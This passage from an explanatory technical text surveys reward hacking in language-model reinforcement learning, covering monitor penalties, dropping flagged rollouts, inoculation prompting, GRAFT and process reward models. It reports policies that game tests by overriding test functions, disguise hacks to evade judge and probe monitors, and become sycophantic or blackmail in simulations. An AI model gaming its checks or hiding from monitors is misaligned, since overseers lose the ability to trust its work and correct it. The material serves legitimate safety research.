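If the fault lies in the judge, the developer can retrain it on its mistakes or, if the judge grades with a rubric, use Rubric Dropout. Either method usually reduces hacking without ending it.

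### Penalise flagged rollouts or drop them

The next option is a training monitor, a separate check that flags suspected hacks. The developer can subtract a penalty from each flagged rollout's reward, or drop the rollout from the update. A penalty pushes the policy away from whatever behavior the monitor flags, while dropping the rollout only stops training from reinforcing that behavior.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared the two on programming problems. Each prompt names the function that will test the policy's program. If the program defines its own function with that name, its version replaces the real one, and a wrong answer can pass. A rollout earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. Qwen3-4B almost never used this loophole before training, but it learned to use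 it in all ten runs without a monitor.

Suppose a monitor misses 20% of hacks and flags 5% of honest attempts, and the penalty is 3 points, the same as the reward for passing. The policy can solve 20% of the problems honestly.

| | Average reward without the monitor | Average reward with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Hack | 3.5 | 0.2 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.10 |
| Honest attempt | 0.2 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.10 | 1.10 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.95 |

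The monitor catches four hacks in five, yet hacking still pays slightly better than honest work. If the policy could solve half the problems, an honest attempt would average 1.85 and hacking would no longer pay. In general, if the monitor misses a share $m$ of hacks and flags a share $f$ of honest attempts, and the policy solves a share $p$ of problems for a reward of $S$, honest work pays better only if the penalty $P$ satisfies

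$$P > \frac{S\,(1-p)}{1-m-f}.$$

With the numbers above, the penalty must exceed 3.2. A penalty of 4 would be enough at any solve rate above zero, but a correct program that the monitor flagged by mistake would then earn −0.5, less than a failing program earns.

Dropping flagged rollouts is less effective when hacks are common. Suppose 20 of 100 rollouts are hacks and 16 are honest successes. Without a monitor, hacks make up 56% of the rollouts that earn full reward. Dropping the flagged rollouts leaves about 4 hacks and 15 honest successes, so the share falls to 21%. But if 60 of the 100 are hacks, 12 hacks and about 8 honest successes remain, and hacks still make up 61% of that group. Dropping also removes half the rollouts in this case, so each remaining hack has more influence on the update.

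Results from a first version of the benchmark, published in December 2025, favoured penalties. With a monitor that was always right, both remedies nearly eliminated hacking, and the policy learned to program at least as well as one trained without the loophole. The researchers then added random errors to the monitor, lowering its accuracy to 90% or 70%. Penalties prevented more hacking than dropping did, but they harmed learning more, because GRPO applies a mistaken penalty to every token of a legitimate program. Across all the monitors tested, policies trained with dropping solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties at the same monitor accuracy. Hacking rose above 20% in four of the runs with dropping and in one with a penalty.

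Each setting had only three runs, and most runs either avoided hacking completely or ended with hacks in 40–60% of answers. A penalty from the 90%-accurate monitor failed in one of its three runs. A penalty from a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, failed in none, even though the probe was only 80% accurate during training. A developer who tried each remedy once could easily have chosen the wrong one.

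### Why realistic monitors failed

Penalties looked much less effective when Wong and colleagues did ten runs per setting and trained for twice as many steps. The monitor was either a probe trained on other kinds of data or a judge, Qwen3 235B, whose prompt described hacking only in general terms. Most runs hacked despite the penalty. The policy ended up slightly better at programming than before training when the monitor was the judge, and slightly worse when it was the probe.

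Simulated monitors with random errors did as well or better, even at 70% accuracy. The calculation above helps explain this, because it assumes that the monitor misses a random 20% of hacks. If the monitor always misses the same recognisable kind of hack, the policy can learn to use only that kind and collect 3.5 points every time, just as it can learn to exploit a judge's repeated mistakes.

When the judge penalized hacks, the model more often added text that made them look legitimate. In the three runs that Wong and colleagues examined, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same rollouts, the accuracy of three other judges that were not used in training fell by 30–34%, so a second language model may not catch the hacks that the first one misses.

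When the probe was the monitor, the policy first exploited existing gaps in the probe's detection. Later, the policy's internal activations shifted so that the probe detected fewer of the hacks. Dropping flagged rollouts instead of penalising them prevented this shift, but the policy still came to hack the reward through the original gaps. When the judge was the monitor, dropping rollouts had no advantage over penalising them.

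Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed hacking better, but they also made the reward depend more on the monitor, which increased the reward the policy could get by evading it. When the penalty had double weight and rose with the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into producing almost only wrong answers.

A more capable judge and easier training problems both helped. GLM 5.1, the more capable judge, held up better during training than Qwen3 235B, although the two had looked about equally accurate beforehand. Policies monitored by GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those monitored by Qwen3 235B. Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. When the policy could already solve 49% of the training problems, 60% of the unmonitored runs hacked, compared with all of them when it could solve 20%. Hacking also began about 70 steps later in runs on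 the easier problems.

Wong and colleagues tried these changes, together with a more sensitive monitor, in a medical setting. Patients' questions ended with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The policy earned full reward for agreeing with a physician's answer and half for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. A plain penalty from the probe did not reduce this sycophancy. The improved probe, which dropped flagged rollouts, reduced it to the level of a policy trained without the faulty reward, but lowered accuracy by about one point. An improved judge reduced it as much without lowering accuracy. In a third setting, where the policy wrote biographies and gained reward by inventing facts, the improved judge stopped the hacking but the improved probe barely reduced it.

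*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* proposes a KL penalty on only the probabilities that the policy assigns to the words of the prompt. The penalty is meant to preserve the policy's understanding of the task while leaving its answers free to change. The method doesn't use a monitor to flag individual rollouts, so the policy has none to evade. On three tasks, hack rates stayed below 3% with the penalty, compared with up to 100% under standard training.

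### Tell the policy that the shortcut is allowed

Developers who use inoculation prompting accept that the policy will hack during training and try to limit what else it learns from doing so. They state in the training prompt that the shortcut is allowed, then remove that statement before deploying the model.

The reasoning is that rewarding a policy for cheating against its developer's wishes also trains it to break rules, and this may be what carries over into deception and sabotage. If the prompt permits the shortcut, taking it breaks no rule, so the reward reinforces the shortcut without reinforcing disobedience.

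Anthropic tested this in November 2025 in the experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that prompts permitting hacking greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings against hacking led to far more of it. A warning doesn't stop the reward from favouring the hack, so a policy that hacks anyway also learns to ignore the warning. Later training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation but not in programming tasks. Anthropic says it already uses inoculation when training Claude, as a backstop against hacks it fails to detect.

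Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the model on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest solutions failed. Policies that learned to hack without an inoculation prompt became more likely to blackmail someone or frame a colleague in simulated scenarios. Inoculated policies also learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were close to those of policies that never learned to hack.

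Permission to hack seems to work only if it is in the prompt. Jose and Stastny also tried to instil it beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described hacking favourably, even when challenged, but after it had learned to hack, it was more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents.

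Not every test of inoculation has found a benefit. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable improvement in the models they tested. In the December 2025 benchmark, which measured hacking itself and not its wider effects, inoculation gave modest and inconsistent protection. Some policies rarely hacked once the prompt was removed, while others hacked almost as much as they would have without inoculation. The prompt that protected best also did the most harm to programming ability. These results don't contradict Anthropic's, since a model can keep cheating at code without becoming deceptive elsewhere, but they mean that an inoculated model can still cheat.

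Inoculation may also hide the wider misbehaviour instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned inoculated models on examples of bad behaviour, such as insecure code and obvious lies. The models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even when the two had opposite meanings. The effect was weaker, but did not disappear, when the models learned from their own outputs or from examples that included reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually involves both, so it may carry less of this risk.

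### Confine the hacking and then delete it

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, let the policy learn its hacks in a part of the network that the developer can delete. Their method, Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning or GRAFT, works as follows:

1. The developer freezes the original model and adds two equal sets of new parameters, called "retain" and "forget".
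2. The policy produces rollouts with both sets switched on, and the faulty reward scores them without any penalty.
3. A monitor flags the hacks it recognises.
4. Unflagged rollouts update both sets. Flagged rollouts update only the forget set, at double strength.
5. The policy also practises with the forget set switched off, usually on separate tasks that offer no way to cheat. Ward and colleagues call these anchor tasks.
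6. After training, the developer deletes the forget set.

If $g_U$, $g_F$ and $g_A$ are the updates called for by the unflagged, flagged and anchor rollouts, the two sets receive

$$g_{\text{retain}} = g_U + g_A, \qquad g_{\text{forget}} = g_U + 2g_F.$$

The doubling matters because a flagged rollout changes only half of the new parameters. Without the doubling, the rollout would have about half its usual effect, and the monitor would act as a hidden penalty on the hacks it detected.

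GRAFT also changes how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose a group contains two flagged hacks that score 1, an honest success that scores 1 and an honest failure that scores 0. The ordinary group mean is 0.75. Before division by the standard deviation, the two honest rollouts therefore have advantages of +0.25 and −0.75, which together push the retain set away from honest answers. GRAFT instead subtracts the mean of the unflagged rollouts, 0.5, which gives them advantages of +0.5 and −0.5.

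Hacks that the monitor misses still update both sets, so it isn't obvious why deleting the forget set should remove those hacks. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons, though the evidence for the last two is weak. First, a policy that already earns full reward from a hack the monitor recognises gains nothing by finding another. Second, if the forget set makes all kinds of hacking more likely, the policy gives an unflagged hack a higher probability, so that hack changes the retain set less. Third, the forget set may absorb most of the change because it already contains what is useful for hacking.

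In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target and return both its solution and the code that tests it. The monitor recognised only one hack, replacing the test with one that always passes. With a penalty, the policy stopped using that hack completely but cheated in another way on about 26% of rollouts. The monitor missed this, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that the policy was honest.

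With GRAFT, the policy used the recognised hack on up to 38% of rollouts during training. After Ward and colleagues deleted the forget set, it hacked in 1.6% of cases, compared with 4.7% before training. When the problems offered no way to cheat, it solved 79.2% of them, up from 60.2%. When they updated both sets on every rollout and then deleted one, the policy still hacked about 22% of the time, so most of the improvement came from sending the flagged updates to one set. Inoculation prompting did worse than GRAFT in this experiment, but as well as GRAFT when only half the prompts offered a way to cheat.

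Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded programming sessions, half of which contained cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating sessions. When prompted to cheat, the finished model did so on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained only on honest sessions cheated on about 30%. Without that instruction, most methods held the cheating rate below 5%, so the test barely distinguished them. Each method had only one training run.

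Ward and colleagues have tested GRAFT in reinforcement learning only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, on tasks with a single response. The monitors in those tests were simple rules with planted blind spots, and a language-model monitor might fail in messier ways. They also chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often GRAFT would be the better choice in practice.

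GRAFT can also reduce the policy's ability more than a penalty does. Useful skills may end up in the forget set and be lost with it. If the policy hacks on every rollout, it has no real attempts at the task to learn from. When the policy did not practice with the forget set switched off, its performance fell to almost nothing in two of six small test environments. The policy also keeps hacking throughout training, which could be dangerous if its actions affect real systems.

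### Which remedies reward hiding

Training rewards a policy for hiding its hacks if hidden hacks get a higher reward than visible ones. The table compares the remedies on this point.

| Remedy | A hack that the monitor flags | A hack that the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Loses reward | Full reward |
| Dropping | No effect on training | Full reward |
| Inoculation prompting | Full reward | Full reward |
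| GRAFT | Full reward, but changes only the part to be deleted | Full reward, and changes both parts |

A penalty pushes policies most strongly towards hiding their hacks. Dropping pushes them less strongly but can have much the same result. In Ward and colleagues' small environments, policies trained with either remedy kept hacking, almost entirely in ways the monitor couldn't detect. Policies trained with GRAFT showed no preference for undetectable hacks before the deletion, so the monitor remained a fair guide to their hacking.

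Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that selecting against observed hacks may only make the tendency to hack harder to see. Penalizing a model's written reasoning can have the same effect, according to earlier research that Wong and colleagues cite. When Anthropic added a monitor to its riskier environments, it adapted the design to avoid giving the model a reason to evade the monitor.

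A developer who uses a penalty therefore still needs a second check that isn't used in training. If the monitor detects fewer hacks but the second check doesn't, the policy has probably learned to hide them from the monitor.

### When no remedy is enough

If hacking returns after every repair, the developer should stop the run. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. The developer can then go back to a clean checkpoint and continue without the faulty tasks, although the policy won't learn whatever those tasks would have taught it.

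*A quick list of reward hacking interventions* suggests a way to keep some of that ability. The developer takes a fresh copy of the original model and trains it to imitate the hacked one, using only rollouts that contain no hacking. Imitation needs far fewer examples than reinforcement learning, so the developer can check each one carefully. The new model might still pick up the tendency to hack from examples that look harmless, especially since both models have the same origin. The list gives no test results for this idea.

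Training the hacked model on good examples is easier but may only hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths ordinary helpful conversations. The resulting model gave harmful or deceptive answers to fewer than 0.4% of plain questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in the form of a Python string. Models trained first on insecure code alone still misbehaved on such prompts after further training on 10,000 good examples. Before releasing a model retrained this way, a developer should test it on prompts that closely resemble the tasks on which it learned to cheat, and withhold it if the old behaviour comes back.

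## Scoring each step of a solution

Process supervision rewards the steps of a solution, usually with scores from a process reward model (PRM). Its supporters expect it to make models more accurate and leave less room for cheating.

### Locating the mistake

If a policy writes a ten-step solution and makes a mistake at step seven, a check of the final answer returns 0, and GRPO makes all ten steps less likely, including the six good ones. Labeling each step separately shows which step to change.

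*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) points out that this matters most on hard problems, where most solutions fail and one more failure carries little information. If 90% of solutions fail, learning that one failed provides 0.15 bits. If the mistake is equally likely to be at any of the ten steps, learning its position adds 3.3 bits.

Checking only the answer also rewards bad steps whenever the answer is right. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians look for the first error in solutions by 12 open models. Among solutions with correct final answers, the share containing a faulty step was 3.5% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of olympiad-level problems. Every model in the study made more of these hidden errors as the problems got harder, though newer models may reason more soundly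 on the same problems.

### The safety argument

*The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought, sets out the safety case for scoring each step. Developers can measure whether a result seems good, which isn't the same as whether it is good, and a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work. If people instead approve each step because it makes sense in advance, the system gains nothing by corrupting a measure of the result. Holden Karnofsky, who later wrote about the idea, credited it mainly to Paul Christiano, according to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*.

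*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction. It could raise its reward by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences doesn't increase the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't favour the action for that effect.

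The argument needs several premises, most of which are empirical.

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Rewarding results eventually leads a capable system to game the measure | Empirical |
| People can divide a long task into short steps that make sense on their own | Empirical |
| People, with AI tools if necessary, can recognise a bad step before seeing its result | Empirical |
| The steps people read are the ones that produced the result | Empirical |
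| A step's reward doesn't depend on what happens after it | A choice about how to train |
| Systems limited to approved steps work well enough for developers to use them | Empirical |

Setting each step's reward before its consequences occur removes the incentive to cheat, because training can't favour a step for what it leads to. But a harmful step that looks good still earns full reward, so the protection is only as good as the judgement used to approve steps.

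There is plenty of evidence that policies game measures of results. The evidence for the other empirical premises is weaker. Ought shows how to divide a literature review into clarifying the question, searching for papers, checking the quality of each study and summarising those that pass. Other tasks are harder to supervise step by step. Uesato and colleagues note that a program can optimise a chip's layout using measurements such as power consumption, but approving each design decision requires detailed expert knowledge. They also warn that a model's written steps may not match the reasoning inside its network.

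Ought acknowledges that training a whole system on its results can almost always improve any single measure, and that systems trained this way replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. If process supervision makes models noticeably worse, developers may not adopt it.

### Labels from people

Training a PRM usually requires labelled steps, and it isn't obvious what counts as a step. Most researchers treat each line or paragraph as one, but models break up their text inconsistently, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model divide every solution again. Labelling normally stops at the first error, because it is unclear whether to call later steps correct. If a solution finds that $x$ is 2 when it should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still lead to a wrong answer.

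Finding the first error in a solution is difficult even for experts. The mathematicians in Zheng and colleagues' study hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Up to five people labeled each solution, and the researchers accepted a label once three people agreed on it. The researchers still had to discard about 30% of the solutions.

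### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of outcome and process supervision on a language task, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K word problems. In the outcome condition, over several rounds, the model wrote many solutions to each problem and trained on those with the right final answer. In the process condition, it learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. In the test, each model attempted each problem 96 times and gave its most common answer. Human annotators then checked solutions with correct answers for faulty steps.

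| | Trained on outcomes | Trained on human steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | 23.5% | 22.3% |
| Faulty step, among solutions with the right answer | 19.8% | 11.4% |

Combining the two rows shows that the outcome-trained model gave a right answer with sound reasoning on about 61% of problems, and the process-trained model did so on about 69%. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The outcome-trained model correctly answered that he uses 12 masks every two days, but its working included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

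The difference in reasoning is less certain than it appears in the table, because the annotators often disagreed. If both annotators had to object, the rate of faulty reasoning was 7.9% for the outcome-trained model and 4.8% for the process-trained model. If one objection was enough, the rates were 31.7% and 18.0%.

This part of the study also compared outcomes with imitation, without anyone scoring the model's own steps. To test step scores, Uesato and colleagues trained a PRM on 9,856 human step labels. They trained another reward model only on whether each solution reached the right answer. Surprisingly, the second model agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Recognising a sound step is probably easier for a model than working out the answer.

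They then used each reward model to choose solutions for further training and to pick the final answers. With the PRM, 12.9% of final answers were wrong and 3.8% of correct answers had faulty reasoning. With the reward model trained on answers, the figures were 12.7% and 3.4%, so human step labels brought no advantage here. Uesato and colleagues expect the two kinds of feedback to agree less outside maths, because a faulty step rarely helps solve a maths problem, but manipulating a user may well raise the user's rating.

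### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and about 800,000 step labels. Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative and usually stopped at the first negative one. Most of the solutions they saw had a wrong final answer but a high score from the latest PRM, so each label was likely to correct one of the PRM's mistakes. In a smaller simulation, labels were about 2.6 times as useful when solutions were chosen this way rather than at random.

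The PRM, built from GPT-4, estimates the probability $p_t$ that step $t$ is correct. The score of a solution with $T$ steps is the probability that all of them are:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

Multiplying the step scores together slightly favours short solutions. If every step has a 98% chance of being right, a ten-step solution scores 0.82 and a twenty-step solution scores 0.67. Using the lowest step score instead made little difference.

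A model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and the PRM picked one for each problem. Its choice had the right final answer on 78.2% of problems. The PRM did better than both a majority vote and a reward model trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions to each, the PRM picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

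The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. They used the large PRM as a cheap substitute for human labellers and trained the small models on the same solutions with different labels. Step labels worked better than whole-solution labels at every amount of data. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM worked better than labels based on the final answer alone, because the PRM could reject a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Detecting these solutions and locating mistakes therefore both seem to help.

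### Is process supervision free?

A safer method is said to carry an "alignment tax" if it reduces performance. Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, because their process reward model (PRM) was both safer in principle and better at finding right answers. The result is real, but it supports a narrower claim.

Above all, the experiment didn't train a policy. The PRM only selected from solutions by a model that never changed. Selecting the best of $n$ samples moves the output away from the original model by a KL divergence of at most

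$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is about 6.5 nats for 1,860 solutions. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and it can make a mistake that fools the PRM far more common. The PRM did make such mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The solution counted five ways for the bags to end up the same instead of ten, giving a probability of 1/6 instead of 1/3, and the PRM didn't notice.

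The comparison also ignores the work needed to produce the labels. A program can check final answers with almost no human effort, while labeling steps took people a great deal of work. Lightman and colleagues suggest that a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which would explain why Uesato and colleagues found similar final-answer accuracy with both methods.

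Maths is also a poor place to measure this tax, because bad steps seldom help there and a model loses little by avoiding them. The safety argument is about steps that work but that people wouldn't approve of. For example, a model giving business advice might increase sales by misleading customers, and forbidding this could reduce its measured performance. According to both the paper and OpenAI's public summary, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, it is unknown how far the results extend beyond maths.

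### Counting correct endings

To avoid paying for human labels, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined a good step as one from which a model can reach the right answer. A model called the completer finishes the solution $N$ times from a given step, and a program counts the correct endings, $c$. The step then gets either a soft label or a hard label:

$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{c}{N}, \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

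Suppose a coat costs £80. A shop cuts the price by 10%, then cuts the new price by 20%. What does the coat cost now? The right answer is £57.60. The table shows a solution with invented counts from eight completions per step.

| Step | Is it right? | Correct endings | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop makes two cuts, one after the other. | Yes | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| The first cut is 20%, which leaves £64. | No | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 |
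| The other cut is 10%, which leaves £57.60. | Follows from the mistake | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |

The middle step is false, because the coat cost £72 after the first cut. But the order of the cuts doesn't affect the final price, so the completer gets the right answer whenever it takes off 10% next. In the other three completions, it takes off 20% again and gets £51.20. The false step is therefore marked correct under the hard label and gets more than half credit under the soft label. A completer can also reach the right answer by correcting an earlier mistake, in which case the wrong step again gets credit.

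Sound steps can also be labeled as wrong. If a problem is so hard that the completer succeeds only 10% of the time from a sound step, all eight completions fail 43% of the time, and the step gets a hard label of 0. The method can't distinguish this step from a wrong one from which the completer recovers equally often, and the wrong step has a 57% chance of getting a hard label of 1.

Sun and colleagues, in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, try to reduce the error from using so few completions. Running more completions makes the soft label more precise, but it also makes the hard label more likely to credit a wrong step. With 16 completions, the wrong step in the last example would get credit 81% of the time. Even a perfect estimate would measure the chance of reaching a right answer, not whether the step is correct.

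Counted labels also lose much of the protection described in the safety argument, because they depend on the outcomes a step leads to. If the final check can be fooled, a step that helps fool it gets a high label.

The labels can still help choose answers. From 256 solutions that a 67-billion-parameter model generated for each MATH problem, *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM chose a correct one 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% for a reward model trained on final answers.

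### What the Qwen team learned

The Qwen team at Alibaba tried counted labels on a large scale and got disappointing results (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*). The team then trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. One source was a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which read each solution and labeled each step as correct or incorrect.

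The PRMs took two tests. In the first, each PRM picked one of eight solutions, and a program checked the final answer. The second was ProcessBench, in which the PRM must find the first faulty step or recognise that there isn't one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with an error, $a$, and the accuracy on solutions without one, $b$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

| Source of the step labels | Labelled solutions | Right answer picked from eight | ProcessBench F1 |
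|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, *Math-Shepherd*'s data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Counting, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge, same Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, Lightman and colleagues' data | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels gave by far the best error detection with the least data, even though they covered only MATH problems. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of the benchmark, the PRM trained on Qwen's counted labels wrongly flagged an error in 46% of the error-free solutions. This is consistent with the completer often failing to solve hard problems even from a correct step.

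When the PRMs were used to pick answers, those with the three larger scores in that column ranked in almost the opposite order, and none of these PRMs beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain that this test can penalize a good PRM. A PRM may lose a point for rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, while one that misses the error gains the point. Many PRMs also seem to have come to judge the final answer. For four of the open PRMs the team examined, the last step received the lowest score in a solution more than 40% of the time.

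This also weakens the evidence from earlier studies that tested PRMs only by which answers they chose. Such a test can show that a PRM is useful for selecting answers, but not that it recognises good reasoning.

To address this, the Qwen team kept a solution for training only if counting and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This removed about 60% of the data. A PRM trained on the remainder found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team then built a larger filtered set and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and picked a right answer 67.6% of the time, slightly better than a majority vote. Hard labels worked better than soft ones after filtering, and the best rule was still to reject a step only if all eight completions failed.

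Even this PRM found the faulty step in only 53.9% of solutions that had reached the right answer despite an error. A version with 72 billion parameters found it in 58.1%. On ProcessBench as a whole, the larger PRM scored 78.3, while OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model not trained as a PRM, scored 87.9. A developer with access to a good reasoning model may therefore do better to use it instead of a PRM to check the steps, though this costs more per solution. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) found that such models judged solutions best when they assessed both the steps and the final result.

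### Step scores without labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a process reward model (PRM) without step labels or known answers. Their method uses the probabilities that an ordinary language model already assigns to words like "correct" and "incorrect".

They put a plus sign after each step assumed to be correct and a minus sign after the supposed first error. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the model's probabilities for the two signs after step $t$, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

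$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+.$$

For example, suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 to a plus sign at steps one, two and three of a solution. The probability that the first error is at step two is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. The same calculation gives 10% for step one, 11% for step three and 16% for no error, so the first error is most likely at step two.

A model's judgement of a single solution is often poor, so Gadetsky and colleagues put several solutions into one text and scored them together. Each solution and its proposed error serves as an example for judging the next. This created a loophole, because proposing an error at the same position in every solution could give a very high combined score, whether or not the errors were there. They added a correction for this, then used reinforcement learning to train a PRM to propose errors with high combined scores.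 Once trained, the PRM reads each solution separately. Training took about five and a half hours on eight GPUs, compared with four and a quarter for a PRM trained on human labels.

The resulting PRM averaged 48.4 across the four parts of ProcessBench, up from 37.2 for the original model scoring each solution on its own. The gain is substantial, but the baseline was weak. In the Qwen team's tests, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had scored 61.2 just by writing a critique of each solution, and the team's best small PRM had scored 73.5.

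When picking one of eight solutions, the unsupervised PRM was right 60.1% of the time, and a PRM trained the same way on human labels was right 60.0% of the time. Gadetsky and colleagues see this as evidence that a PRM can be useful without locating errors precisely. But all ten PRMs in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so the test could hardly have shown a difference. As a training reward, which is more demanding, the unsupervised PRM held up better than the supervised one.

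Step labels still seem to matter for finding errors. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the Qwen team's PRM had the best overall result on ProcessBench, thanks to its large set of them, while a PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels did very badly.

A PRM trained without labels also has no outside source to correct its original model's consistent mistakes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that feedback becomes more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence. If the policy comes from the same model as the PRM, it may already make the mistakes that the PRM can't detect.

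## Training against step scores

Once a PRM's scores become the reward, the policy learns to write whatever scores well, and what scores well depends heavily on how the training code combines the step scores.

### Combining the scores

Suppose a PRM scores each step from 0 to 1. One rollout solves the problem in three steps, which score 0.8 each because the PRM assigns a small probability of error to them. Another has ten empty steps, such as "Let's think about this carefully", and never gives an answer. Each of these steps scores 0.9 because it contains nothing false.

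| Reward | Ten empty steps | Three real steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| Lowest score | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Product of the scores | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Sum × check of the final answer | 0 | 2.4 |
| Lowest score × check of the final answer | 0 | 0.8 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, the empty rollout scores much higher than the real solution, and the policy can raise its reward further by adding more empty steps. Using the lowest step score removes the benefit of extra steps, but the empty rollout still scores higher. The product is higher for the real solution only because the empty rollout is so long. A rollout with a single empty step would get 0.9, which is more than either. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the logarithm of each step's probability as its reward, and adding these logarithms ranks solutions in the same order as multiplying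 the probabilities.

The check is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so multiplying by it gives the empty rollout a reward of 0. This protection fails if the policy can attach a correct answer to empty steps, for instance by guessing. Summing the step scores also still rewards padding. Adding the ten empty steps to the correct solution raises its reward from 2.4 to 11.4, while using the lowest step score keeps it at 0.8. If every rollout for a prompt fails, the policy still learns nothing from that prompt.

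### Adding the scores or taking the lowest

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the sum with the minimum in real training. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with all the reward that follows it. If $r_i$ is the score of step $i$ in a solution of $n$ steps, step $t$ gets

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} r_i,$$

leaving out the optional discount for later rewards. Cheng and colleagues replaced this with

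$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{up to and including the worst step} \\ 0 & \text{after it.} \end{cases}$$

A rollout from their training shows the difference. The policy had to rotate a complex number. It spent three steps planning and six calculating, with mistakes along the way in the calculation. This PRM could give negative scores. The sum gave the three planning steps credit of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and gave every later step negative credit. Training on such rollouts taught the policy to plan without ever solving the problem. An approximate version of the minimum gave all nine steps small negative credit, with the largest penalty at the first mistake.

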